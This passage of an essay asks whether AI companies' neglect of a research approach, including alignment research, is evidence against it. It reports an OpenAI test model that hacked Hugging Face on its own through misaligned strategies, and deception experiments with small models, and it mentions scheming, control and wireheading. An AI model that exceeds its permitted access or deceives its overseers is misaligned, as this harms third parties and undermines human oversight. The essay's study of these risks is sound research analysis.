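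But companies still favour discoveries made in hubs over the same discoveries made elsewhere, so they probably miss some good work. The biochemist Eugene Goldwasser purified the hormone erythropoietin at the University of Chicago and approached several drug companies, which ignored him. Amgen eventually took an interest and used his findings to develop Epogen, one of the most successful drugs ever sold. The case supports both sides, since most of the industry overlooked a very valuable discovery, but one company's interest was enough to get it developed.

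Bikard and Marx suspect that more undervalued discoveries lie outside hubs than inside them, but a funder would have to search a much larger and, on average, weaker body of research to find them. Bikard and Marx didn't test whether companies lose or gain by concentrating on hubs.

### What carries over to AI

The cancer results depend on patents, regulators and patients' lifespans, none of which has a close match in AI. An AI company can try a training method on a small model within weeks, and it can usually sell the improved model without first spending years proving its benefits to a regulator. Its advantage over competitors also tends to start when it releases a product, not when it has the idea, and to last until they catch up. In Budish and colleagues' model, a firm whose protection starts at release loses none of it by spending longer on development, so patents would no longer explain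 why firms neglect slow projects, although a rival may still finish first.

Short-termism could also affect AI firms, but in the illustrative table it has a smaller effect than patent expiry. If patent protection never ended, the impatient firm's figure would fall from 58% to 37% as the wait grew from three years to 18. For a five-year AI project, it would be about 55%. Nobody knows how much of the cancer result comes from short-termism, so it is unclear how much of that result would remain in AI.

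The need for quick measurement is more likely to apply to AI. Benchmarks are something like surrogate endpoints, because they are standard tests whose scores stand in for how useful a system will be. If an approach improves those scores, a company has early evidence that the approach is worth continuing. One project SPRIND chose aims to build a system that keeps learning through years of use, and there may be no equally quick test for that. If a juror finds that no such test exists, firms' neglect of the approach is weaker evidence against it.

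A public funder can sometimes supply the missing measure. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, found that high blood pressure and high LDL cholesterol are major risk factors for heart disease. After later trials supported this, companies could win approval for statins and other heart drugs by showing that the drugs lowered blood pressure or cholesterol, without waiting to see whether they prevented deaths. No single company had much reason to pay for the study, because its competitors could have used the results too.

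However, the American think tank IFP warns that badly validated surrogate endpoints can direct money to ineffective drugs, and discusses aducanumab, an Alzheimer's treatment that regulators approved in 2021. A flawed benchmark could similarly draw AI companies towards approaches that only appear to work.

Inattention is harder to predict. In Bikard and Marx's data, Microsoft and IBM were among the three companies whose patents cited the most academic papers, and about a quarter of the papers those three cited came from hubs. But the simultaneous discoveries came mostly from the life sciences, where checking a result can take months of laboratory work. An AI company that doubts a university's training method can often test it in days, at least if the method should work on small models. AI companies' neglect of a well-known method of this kind is therefore probably stronger evidence against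 it than a drug company's neglect of an academic finding.

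## Whether AI companies pass over good approaches

Critics suspect that AI companies all work on much the same thing, although the companies can test ideas so quickly that a juror might expect them to have tried most of the promising ones. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) looked for evidence of this in *A narrowing of AI research?*, first posted in 2020. They collected 1.84 million papers from arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review, and picked out those on AI. An algorithm then sorted the words in their abstracts into more than 550 topics, such as recommendation systems, medical scans and automated theorem proving.

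### What the narrowing study found

Klinger and colleagues measured the diversity of these topics in three ways. Balance is high when papers are spread evenly over the topics. Weitzman diversity adds up how different the topics are from one another, however many papers each has. Rao-Stirling diversity takes both into account. If topics i and j have shares si and sj of the papers, and dij is the distance between them, it is the sum over all pairs of topics of

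si × sj × dij.

Two topics are close together if they often occur in the same papers. A hypothetical field has 100 papers each on image recognition, object detection and theorem proving. The two vision topics are 0.2 apart, and theorem proving is 0.9 from both. The field then grows to 1,200 papers on each vision topic, while theorem proving stays at 100.

| Measure | 100 papers on each topic | After the vision topics grow |
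|---|---|---|
| Balance (1 minus the sum of the squared shares) | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Rao-Stirling diversity | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Weitzman diversity | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Two of the three measures fall sharply, although there is as much work on theorem proving as before.

In the real data, balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread, and stopped rising around 2017. Weitzman diversity mostly levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis with a different definition of AI and a different way of finding topics, though some versions showed a slight decline. So the "narrowing" in the paper's title was mainly a halt in the growth of diversity.

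They then compared papers involving companies with the rest. In random samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, the company papers were less diverse on every version of every measure. Companies did relatively more work on language, vision, online advertising and the hardware for training neural networks, and relatively less on health, the ethics of AI and symbolic methods, which reason with explicit rules.

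A comparison of 188 organisations gives weaker support. Companies tended to have narrower research than other organisations that published as much, but for balance and Rao-Stirling diversity the difference was clearly larger than chance would explain in only three of twelve versions of the analysis. Some of the most prestigious American universities, including MIT and Stanford, were among the narrowest, along with Google and Microsoft, so the profit motive can't be the whole explanation. These universities also work closely with companies, however.

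Klinger and colleagues found that companies accounted for only about a tenth of the participation in AI papers, but that papers involving companies received about twice as many citations as other papers, even after adjusting for topic. They suspect that companies influence the rest of the field to follow their research direction, but they didn't test this. Their data may omit small start-ups and can't include research that companies keep secret.

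### What has happened since

Studies with newer data mostly find more concentration, but they describe the whole field, not just companies. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 papers from AI conferences and journals into 150 topics. Inequality between the topics fell until about 2012 and then rose. This conflicts with Klinger and colleagues' finding that diversity kept growing until 2017, but the samples are very different. Only 6% of Klinger and colleagues' AI papers date from 2012 or before, while Zhou and colleagues included many journals that had long published work on older methods such as fuzzy logic and expert systems.

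In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the words in pairs of papers and found that papers across computer science became steadily more alike between 2015 and 2025. They attribute the trend to the growth of deep learning and generative AI. They found no such trend in physics or mathematics.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword about language models. In 2025, 3,720 did, almost a fifth of the total. But the conferences grew so fast that the number of papers without such a keyword also nearly doubled, from about 8,400 in 2022 to about 16,100 in 2025.

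*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) reports that several other areas of machine learning, including classical inference, fairness theory and graph learning, had fewer papers in 2022–2024 than in 2019–2021.

### Why a narrower field may have chosen well

None of this shows that anyone dropped a good approach. A field will narrow if researchers try ten approaches and move to the one that works far better than the others, but it will narrow in the same way if they follow a famous laboratory without checking its results. Klinger and colleagues accept that some of the diversity they measured may have had little value. Some academics may have kept using older methods out of habit, or because they lacked the skills or computers for newer ones.

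Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, report results consistent with companies choosing well. Purely academic teams produced more novel work, but all-company teams were more likely to write highly cited papers and several times more likely to produce state-of-the-art models. However, companies also have more computing power, which helps them produce leading models even when they haven't chosen the best approach.

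Approaches that companies ignored and that later succeeded would be more informative. Deep learning is the most famous candidate. Researchers introduced many of its key ideas in the 1950s and 1980s, but couldn't use them on a large scale until the 2010s, when they had enough data and could run their programs on graphics chips designed for video games. A company that turned down neural networks in 1995 may have been right, given the computers of the time, but by 2012 its refusal was no longer a good reason to ignore them. A juror should therefore ask when companies last had reason to test an approach, and what has become cheaper since.

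Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, are a more recent example of a sudden rise. Khanbayov and Kurban found almost no papers on them before 2021, about 128 in 2022 and 2,101 in 2025. The counts include everyone's papers, so they don't show whether companies were late. Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict such surges from early publication patterns, and 27% of the topics they flagged surged, compared with 13.5% of all topics. An obscure approach can become central within three years, but most don't, even among those that show early signs of growth.

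### Scaling as a safe way to spend

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, has explained why companies might have neglected good ideas. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that from 2012 to 2020 researchers tried many things to see what worked. Around 2020 they realised that they could reliably improve a language model by using more data, more computing power and a larger network. Companies loved this low-risk way to invest, he said, because they knew they would get something for buying more computing power, whereas researchers told to come up with a new idea might find nothing.

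Sutskever dates the end of this age of scaling to roughly 2025. He expects a return to research, partly because training data is finite and partly because he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform the models.

His explanation is plausible, but risk alone is not enough. Suppose €10 million spent on computing reliably earns €12 million, while the same sum spent on an untested idea has a 10% chance of earning €200 million and otherwise earns nothing. The idea earns €20 million on average, but a manager who backs it will usually lose the money. A large company could avoid most of this risk by backing thirty such ideas at once. If their chances were independent, it would have about an 82% chance of making a profit. Risk could therefore explain why a rich company ignored good ideas only if the company judged managers on single projects, or lacked the researchers and computing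 power to pursue many ideas at once.

Sutskever thought companies weren't making much use of value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well the work is going, so that a model can learn before it reaches the end. Patel replied that DeepSeek had described reasons why this might be hard to do. Sutskever said this showed a lack of faith in deep learning, and that he fully expected people to use value functions in future, if they weren't already. He added that a model could learn the same things without a value function, but more slowly.

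Sutskever worked inside OpenAI for most of the period he describes, so he knows more than an outsider about how a leading company chose its research. But he now runs a company that takes the opposite approach, and he benefits if investors believe his rivals have neglected good ideas. He also gave no figures for how much companies spent on research into new methods.

Evidence from Anthropic strongly suggests that companies did substantially more than scale. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more computing power) had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The company must therefore have looked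 hard for better methods and found some.

Kaplan's statement doesn't show how widely companies search, though. Twenty-four separate improvements of 10% each would make training almost ten times as efficient, even if all were adjustments to the same kind of model. A single new kind of model might bring the same gain. If companies search mostly among adjustments, their neglect is strong evidence against an adjustment but much weaker evidence against a new kind of model, which is what SPRIND wants.

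Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company team that wants to test an unusual model has to compete for computing power with colleagues who can promise smaller but surer improvements.

### New companies that bet against the old ones

Supporters of efficient neglect would reply to Sutskever that researchers with good ideas can start their own companies, as he did. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying he had identified "a mountain that's a bit different from what I was working on".

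Investors responded quickly. SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had ten employees, and $2 billion more in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). In July 2026 the chip company Nvidia invested an undisclosed sum, which Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put at about $5 billion.

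SSI has shown the public very little in return. It had no product or revenue when Nvidia invested (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). In late August, one of its investors said that SSI would launch its first language model within days, but as of early December no news outlet appears to have reported a launch.

SSI said that its research was now worth scaling and that Nvidia's money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Its strategy is therefore less opposed to scaling than it first appears. Sutskever objects to scaling one recipe while neglecting the search for others, and a new recipe may also need a lot of computing power.

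Nvidia saw some of SSI's confidential research before it invested, so its decision is better evidence about the research than the decision of an investor who relied on Sutskever's reputation. But Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI needs. Globes expects SSI's chip purchases to repay the investment, so Nvidia could do well even if the research failed.

SSI's secrecy also makes it hard to tell which neglected approach it is pursuing, if any. Globes reported speculation that SSI had found a way for a model to update its weights while reading a document, so that it keeps what it learns. One of the projects in SPRIND's competition has a similar aim. If the speculation is right, a juror who found no published company work on that problem and concluded that companies were neglecting it would be wrong, because SSI had worked on it in secret.

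Other well-known researchers have started companies. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded one on the view that language models alone won't lead to human-level intelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, co-founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. It released its first model in July 2026, which shows that a new company can enter the field quickly, but it is less clearly a bet on an approach that the large companies ignored.

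Numenta and Vicarious both tried to build AI from ideas about how the brain works, and neither produced a system that displaced mainstream deep learning. This is weak evidence that other companies were right to leave such ideas alone. But if one such venture in ten succeeded and earned investors fifty times their money, funding them would be an excellent investment, even though any two would both fail 81% of the time.

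The same arithmetic explains why investors would pay so much for part of a company with nothing to sell. Ignoring delays and later share issues, a valuation of $32 billion makes sense if SSI has a 2% chance of becoming worth $1.6 trillion. New companies can therefore pursue very risky approaches that other firms neglect, if the possible profit is enormous and the founders can persuade investors to take them seriously.

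That leaves out many good approaches. An investor has little reason to fund a training method that is easy to copy. The same goes for research on the ethics of AI, which Klinger and colleagues found that companies did relatively little of. An unknown team might also struggle to raise €3 million for an idea that would attract $1 billion if Sutskever proposed it.

Neglect takes time to correct, even when a famous founder pursues a potentially very profitable idea. By Sutskever's dates, companies had concentrated on scaling for about four years when he founded SSI. Two years later, outsiders still can't tell whether he was right. For an approach that could make a company rich, a decade of neglect by both large companies and start-ups is much stronger evidence against it than two years of neglect by large companies alone.

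### An argument from low spending

In December 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts of AI progress, applied efficient neglect to the question of when we would have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. LessWrong's list of posts on the *Efficient Market Hypothesis* includes his question: "What are the best precedents for industries failing to invest in valuable AI research?" He wanted to test an argument that ran roughly as follows. If AGI were close, large companies would be spending far more to reach it first, perhaps half of their research budgets. They weren't, so either AGI wasn't close or they had all failed to see that it was. It seemed unlikely that they were all so incompetent, so AGI probably wasn't close.

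Kokotajlo asked for historical cases of a whole industry being that incompetent, because a lack of such cases would support the argument. He offered the first himself, quoting a blog post about AlphaFold, the program DeepMind used to beat academic groups at predicting the shapes of proteins. The blogger blamed drug companies for letting an outsider with almost no experience of molecular science overtake them on a problem that mattered far more to their business than to DeepMind's owner.

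If the blogger was right, the drug industry had neglected a valuable use of AI despite having money, expertise and a strong commercial interest. But the case also supports a weaker form of efficient neglect, since a company from another industry did the work. Neglect by drug companies was poor evidence against the approach because other firms could pursue it too.

Kokotajlo also asked whether companies might have sensible reasons to hold back. They might expect a government to take over the technology or rivals to steal it, or not want to risk large sums on a mere possibility. One respondent pointed out that corporate research is often secret, so outsiders couldn't be sure how much companies were investing.

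Spending has risen enormously since then. In the November 2025 interview, Patel spoke of investing 1% of GDP in AI. If he meant American GDP, that is roughly $300 billion a year. Much of this pays for chips and data centres rather than research staff, so it isn't directly comparable with the research budgets Kokotajlo had in mind. But companies' low spending in 2020 was a poor guide to what they would spend only five years later.

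The timing helps explain why. Sutskever dates the age of scaling from 2020, when people concluded from the language model GPT-3 and research on scaling that making models larger would keep improving them. Kokotajlo asked his question at the end of that year, when companies had had little time to act on the new evidence and their budgets still reflected their earlier beliefs.

If companies wait for clear evidence before they spend, low spending is weak evidence about events more than a few years away. Suppose companies had a 90% chance of spending little in 2020 if advanced AI was ten years away, and a 99% chance if it was thirty years away. On seeing low spending, someone who had thought the two dates equally likely should have lowered the chance of the earlier one from 50% to about 48%. Low spending would have been much stronger evidence that advanced AI wasn't coming in 2021.

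Anyone who took low spending in 2020 as a sign that advanced AI was far off should, by the same reasoning, take high spending now as a sign that it is closer. Both signs deserve less weight the more companies copy one another.

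## What AI companies leave undone in alignment research

An AI company that finds a cheaper way to train its models keeps at least part of the saving, but if it makes a disaster less likely, it shares the benefit with everyone the disaster would have hurt. Suppose an accident would do €1 trillion of damage, and a safety technique that costs €20 million to develop would make it 0.1 percentage points less likely. On average the technique is worth €1 billion to society. If the company would bear 1% of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, the technique is worth only €10 million to it, and it would lose money by developing it.

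When companies neglect an idea in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, their neglect may be weaker evidence against the idea than it would be in other fields. If companies usually capture little of the value of this research, they will pass over good and bad ideas alike. Serious failures are also rare, so a company can't easily prove to customers that its model is safer than a rival's. When one company's model misbehaves, customers may lose trust in all of them, which further reduces the reward for being careful.

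Some alignment research does have commercial value, though. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training then makes the kind they prefer more likely. Researchers first developed this as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. In a LessWrong discussion, *ceselder's Shortform*, one participant argued that alignment is probably the biggest obstacle to the commercial use of AI agents, because customers don't want a system that leaks personal data or cheats on the tests for its own code. Another agreed only in part, and doubted that work to stop models from scheming (hiding their real aims) would make AI more profitable. So a juror who sees that companies neglect an alignment proposal has to ask whether it is the kind of research that would make AI more profitable.

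### What three companies published

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The papers are about making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, a somewhat broader aim than alignment. The researchers sorted them into nine approaches and added two more on which they had found no papers from these companies.

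They also asked what a company would gain from each approach, such as a better reputation, help complying with regulations, or more useful products. They used these incentives to predict how the companies' research would change over the next few years.

| Approach | Aim | Papers | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human judgements, including of work that people struggle to assess | 31 | No large decline |
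| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out from a model's internals what it believes and how it reasons | 19 | No large decline |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | No large decline |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 | No large decline |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Find and reduce any tendency to gather power or resources | 3 | Some growth, especially if models start to do this |
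| Honest AI | Make models report what they really believe | 3 | Some growth, if results are promising |
| Safety by design | Develop new kinds of AI that are safer from the start | 2 | Continued neglect |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from models | 2 | Some growth |
| Model organisms | Build simple misaligned models on purpose, to study them | 1 | Continued neglect |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting with one another | 0 | Continued neglect |
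| Control | Limit the damage that a misaligned model could do | 0 | Some growth, if outsiders show that it works |

The most popular approach was also the one that had most obviously improved the companies' products. Even within that approach, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods that bring quick benefits over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them.

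Companies have less incentive to research interpretability, because customers hardly notice it. Working on it may attract good researchers, and understanding a model better may help a company improve it. But Anthropic wrote most of these interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues thought the company's history and values might explain them better than profit. If so, one company's interests can determine whether the whole industry seems to neglect an approach.

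### Three reasons for continued neglect

Delaney and colleagues predicted continued neglect of model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, for different reasons.

A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model, even a simple one, may alarm the public and give regulators a reason to act. If one of its products later harms someone, a court may be more likely to find it negligent because it knew of the danger from its own research. This reason for neglect is entirely commercial, since clearer evidence of danger could cause the company more trouble. A reader of the study pointed out that companies could also have an incentive to do this research. A company that tried to produce misaligned models and found it difficult would have evidence that alignment is easy, and so a better case against regulation.

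Companies have little incentive to work on multi-agent safety because, when systems from several companies cause harm together, it is hard to say which company is responsible. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, interactions between trading programs helped to briefly wipe roughly $1 trillion off the American stock market, though none of the programs' owners intended it.

Safety by design includes attempts to build systems with a mathematical proof that their risk stays below some level. This research takes a long time, and its first systems might be less capable than existing ones, so companies have little commercial reason to do it. Some of it may also be too hard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, was once a leading supporter of agent foundations, a branch of this work that tries to define ideas such as agency and intelligence precisely. It moved away from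 agent foundations because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time. The institute had no products to protect, so its withdrawal is better evidence against agent foundations than the companies' neglect is.

For model organisms and multi-agent safety, the commercial reasons are strong enough to explain the neglect, so a juror's estimate should stay close to its starting point, as in the earlier calculation where success wouldn't be profitable. For agent foundations, the estimate should fall further.

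Delaney and colleagues didn't assess how promising each approach was and warned that their study couldn't identify good funding opportunities on its own. Two of them, Delaney and Guest, later wrote *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, which calls on governments and philanthropists to fund research to fill those gaps.

An approach can also deserve outside money even when companies are already working on it. Companies have good reasons to develop safety evaluations, but they also have reasons to make them easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought governments and philanthropists should support independent evaluations no matter how much companies spent on their own evaluations.

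### What the paper count missed

Paper counts are crude because they don't measure how good the papers are, as Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, noted when sharing the study on LessWrong. They also depend on how the researchers search. In the comments, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind wrote that the study's data missed about half of the company's interpretability research from the period. Delaney replied that those papers lacked the right words in their titles and weren't linked from the company's website. Adding them afterwards would have treated the companies inconsistently.

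The zero for multi-agent safety would mislead a juror for the same reason. DeepMind had a team working on interactions between AI systems and had helped develop Melting Pot, a set of tests for behaviour such as cooperation. The count included none of this work, partly because titles like "Melting Pot 2.0" didn't contain the search terms.

Companies have good reasons not to publish some of their research. Explaining how they defend their models may help people attack them, so Delaney and colleagues thought robustness was probably even less neglected than the ten papers suggest. Companies might also withhold honesty research if it improves their products, to keep it from competitors.

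Others may also be working on an approach that companies neglect. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who proposed control, commented that research outside the companies had probably produced more total progress on safety. If academics and charities are already working on an approach, another euro spent on it will do less good than the companies' neglect suggests.

The predictions are now more than two years old. Checking them fairly would require repeating the count with the same definitions, and even that would miss unpublished research. Some of the predictions would also be hard to prove wrong. Another commenter asked why Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up control, when they had found no company papers on it and few incentives to do it. They had expected control to grow only if outsiders first showed that it worked, so continued neglect would also have fitted their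 analysis.

### Research on AI in everyday use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) includes the effects of AI systems after release, which Delaney and colleagues left out. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They then searched all the titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses of AI. A paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

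Companies didn't neglect safety as a whole. About 16% of their generative AI papers dealt with safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities' papers. But the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, most of which takes place before release. Only about 4% of their papers mentioned any of the risky uses, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. The largest topics were these:

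| Topic | University papers (share of their total) | Company papers (share of their total) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |

Commercial incentives explain part of this pattern. Accuracy is the only large topic that made up a bigger share of companies' papers than of universities', and customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes. A study showing that a chatbot is addictive, however, could help someone sue its maker. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots, although Character.ai already faced lawsuits claiming that its chatbots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

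But universities did little of this research either, and they have no chatbots to protect. Strauss and colleagues blame a lack of data. Companies can see what millions of users ask and how their models reply, while outsiders have only a few published collections of conversations and incident reports. This obstacle has little to do with science, and companies don't face it, so difficulty is a poor explanation for their neglect. Strauss and colleagues also think that many company researchers worry more about future catastrophes than about present harms, which would turn their attention to the model and away from its users.

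The keyword search is a rough measure, since only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical papers it counted were about safety and reliability. Companies may also work on a problem without publishing about it. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, even though AI companies use filters to enforce their own rules. The lack of papers in that case reflects secrecy or little interest in publishing rather than a lack of work.

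Funders would find it hard to fill this kind of gap with money alone. A university that received €5 million to study chatbot addiction would still need the companies' records. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies should give approved researchers access to such data, with protections for users' privacy and for companies that might otherwise be sued over the findings.

### When outside money replaces a company's own

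A funder who supports research that companies already have reason to do may achieve nothing, because the companies can respond by spending less on it themselves. For example, a company might be able to run five safety projects, each costing €10 million. The projects would bring in €30 million, €20 million, €15 million, €11 million and €6 million through a better reputation, fewer lawsuits and more useful products. Spending €10 million on making its models more capable would bring in €12 million. The company therefore pays for the three most profitable safety projects and puts the rest of its money into capabilities.

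Now suppose a charity pays a university to do the most profitable of those projects and publish the results. The company saves €10 million, which it spends on capabilities because its next safety project would bring in only €11 million. The world still gets three safety projects, and the charity has in effect paid for capabilities research. If the charity had chosen the €6 million project, the world would have got four.

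In this example, the company turned down the €6 million project only because it wouldn't be profitable, so its neglect is a reason for the charity to fund the project. The charity's money is likely to add research that the company wouldn't have done. If the company had refused because the project was unlikely to work, the charity's money would still add research, but that research probably wouldn't be useful.

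However, the research a company neglects can change quickly. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI model OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face on its own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated this mainly as a security problem, but came to see that its models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. An incident like this makes safety research more valuable to a company. If the €11 million project would now bring in €14 million, the company will pay for it, and a charity that had planned to fund it should fund something else. A survey of company research that ends in July 2024 is therefore a poor guide to which projects companies neglect now.

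Some people go further and argue that visible failures worry companies, governments and the public, who then do more about safety. If outside funders prevent the small failures, companies may do less just before the dangers become much greater. On this view, charitable money is better spent on research that would matter only for far more capable systems than on research that improves the behavior of today's models.

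*Notes on risk compensation* describes another way for safety work to lose its effect. A company with better safety techniques may decide that it can take more risks. For example, if a technique halves the chance that any one model causes an accident, but the company then releases three times as many models, the total risk goes up by about half.

These arguments come from simple models, not from data on how companies changed their budgets when outsiders paid for similar work. Outside research can also lead companies to do more, as Delaney and colleagues expected would happen with control if outsiders showed that it was worth adopting. A university will usually publish its results, while a company might keep the same results secret or stop once its model seemed to behave well. The safest approach is for a funder to ask what companies would do without the grant, and to be most doubtful about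 proposals that a company might well carry out itself within a few months.

### A company that looks for neglected ideas

AE Studio, a software consultancy that spends some of its profits on research, treats the neglect of an approach almost as a reason to pursue it. Its research started with brain-computer interfaces and later turned to alignment, with a programme it calls the "neglected approaches" approach. The programme's first list of ten ideas ranged from copying the brain mechanisms behind empathy to lobbying governments to fund alignment research.

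AE Studio argues that researchers have explored only a small part of the possible approaches, and that many unlikely ideas can add up to a good chance of success. If 100 neglected approaches each independently have a 1% chance of being crucial, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. With 1,000, the chance is over 99%.

The calculation is correct, but its result depends almost entirely on the 1% estimate. If each approach has a 0.01% chance, the chance that at least one of the 100 is crucial is only about 1%. Supporters of efficient neglect would say the lower figure is more realistic, because other researchers have already taken the better ideas. Trying all 100 approaches at €20 million each would cost €2 billion, so a funder would still need some way to choose between them.

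*Neglect*, an essay AE Studio published on its website, argues that experts reject ideas too readily. Its example is a hypothetical plan for solving alignment, a chain of 1,000 links that each have a 0.5% chance of being flawed. A critic checks every link and judges each one correctly 98% of the time. On average, the critic will object to 4.9 of the 5 flawed links and 19.9 of the 995 sound ones. Fewer than 20% of the objections are therefore right, and AE Studio concludes that people who reject a plan because of a weak link are usually mistaken.

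But the plan fails if even one link is flawed. The critic in the example raises about 25 objections. Each is probably wrong, but the chance that all 25 are wrong is less than 1%. The plan had only a 0.7% chance of working to begin with, and the critic's errors don't raise that chance.

The argument works better for a short plan to which the critic has a single objection. With AE Studio's figures, that objection is still about 80% likely to be wrong. But this assumes that only one link in 200 is flawed. If one in ten is flawed, which seems at least as plausible for a new research idea, the same critic's objections are right about 84% of the time. AE Studio gives no evidence for its figures, so its essay shows that experts could be rejecting good ideas by mistake, but not that they usually are.

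### Self-other overlap

AE Studio has tested one idea from the programme in experiments. *Reducing LLM deception at scale with self-other overlap fine-tuning*, by Carauleanu, de Lucena and colleagues, describes the work, which aims to make models more honest. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, partly funded the research through a grants programme.

The idea comes from neuroscience. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) cites studies of how much the brain's representations of oneself and of other people overlap. People with psychopathic traits show less of this overlap in response to pain, and they are more likely to deceive and manipulate others. The researchers reasoned that a model might deceive less if it represented other people more like it represents itself.

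To train for this, they give the model a prompt about itself and a matching prompt about someone else, and record the activity inside the network each time. They then adjust the model's weights to reduce

D(A_self, A_other),

where A_self and A_other are the two sets of internal activity and D measures how different they are. The training doesn't reward the model for honest answers. If the model becomes more honest, the change in its internal activity must be responsible.

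In the test, a would-be burglar wants to know which room to enter, and the model has been told which of two rooms contains something valuable. The model deceives the burglar if it recommends the other room. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* describes training each of three language models five times from different random starting points and testing each trained version on 250 examples. All the training took about 65 minutes in total.

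*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports in its abstract that Mistral 7B, a small language model, gave deceptive answers 95.2% of the time before training and 15.9% after, with no observed loss in general performance. The paper also reports less deception among agents that had learned by trial and error in a simulated environment.

A fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is encouraging that a method that needs so few resources had any effect. But an honest answer in this test helps a burglar, so many people would prefer the model's original behaviour. A small model's answers about rooms are also weak evidence of how the method would affect a much more capable model that has its own reasons to deceive its developers. A model may also need to distinguish itself from others, for example to remember that a user doesn't know what it knows.

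Applying the juror's earlier questions gives mixed evidence about why companies hadn't already tried this method. It is quick and inexpensive, and Delaney and colleagues thought honest AI would be extremely valuable to companies, so it is hard to argue that success would be unprofitable. More likely, nobody at the companies had thought of it, in which case their neglect before 2024 was not evidence against it. After the results appeared, any company could have tested the method within days. If the companies still show no interest after several years, the juror should count that against the method, while allowing for the possibility that one of them may be using it in secret.

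### Neglected ideas that could do harm

The calculations so far rest on the assumption that a bad approach can at worst waste money. Critics of AE Studio's programme pointed out that some of its ideas could make things worse. One idea was to train AI systems on signals from people's brains, so that the systems learn more directly what people want. A critic called this an invitation to wireheading, in which a system learns to manipulate the signal instead of doing what people want. A system that could read brain signals might also learn to deceive the people who judge its work. AE Studio agreed the danger was real, and had itself warned that better brain-computer interfaces could help people with bad intentions or teach AI systems how to manipulate people.

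AE Studio also accepts that its research might speed up AI capabilities, but expects the effect to be negligible compared with everyone else's work. That is reasonable for research on ordinary language models, but less convincing for subjects that AE Studio picked because few people were working on them, where a small team could make a large difference, good or bad.

Even a small chance of harm can change the decision. In the earlier example, a €20 million approach with a 2.3% chance of yielding €1 billion was barely worth funding. If it also has a 1% chance of doing €1 billion of harm, its average return falls from €23 million to €13 million, and a funder should turn it down. If firms neglect the approach because it would be unprofitable for them, its chance of success is 9.5%, and its average return is still €85 million with the same risk of harm.

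It is often hard to tell whether alignment research does more good than harm. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who thinks AI safety is a great cause but accepts that his own overall effect may turn out negative.

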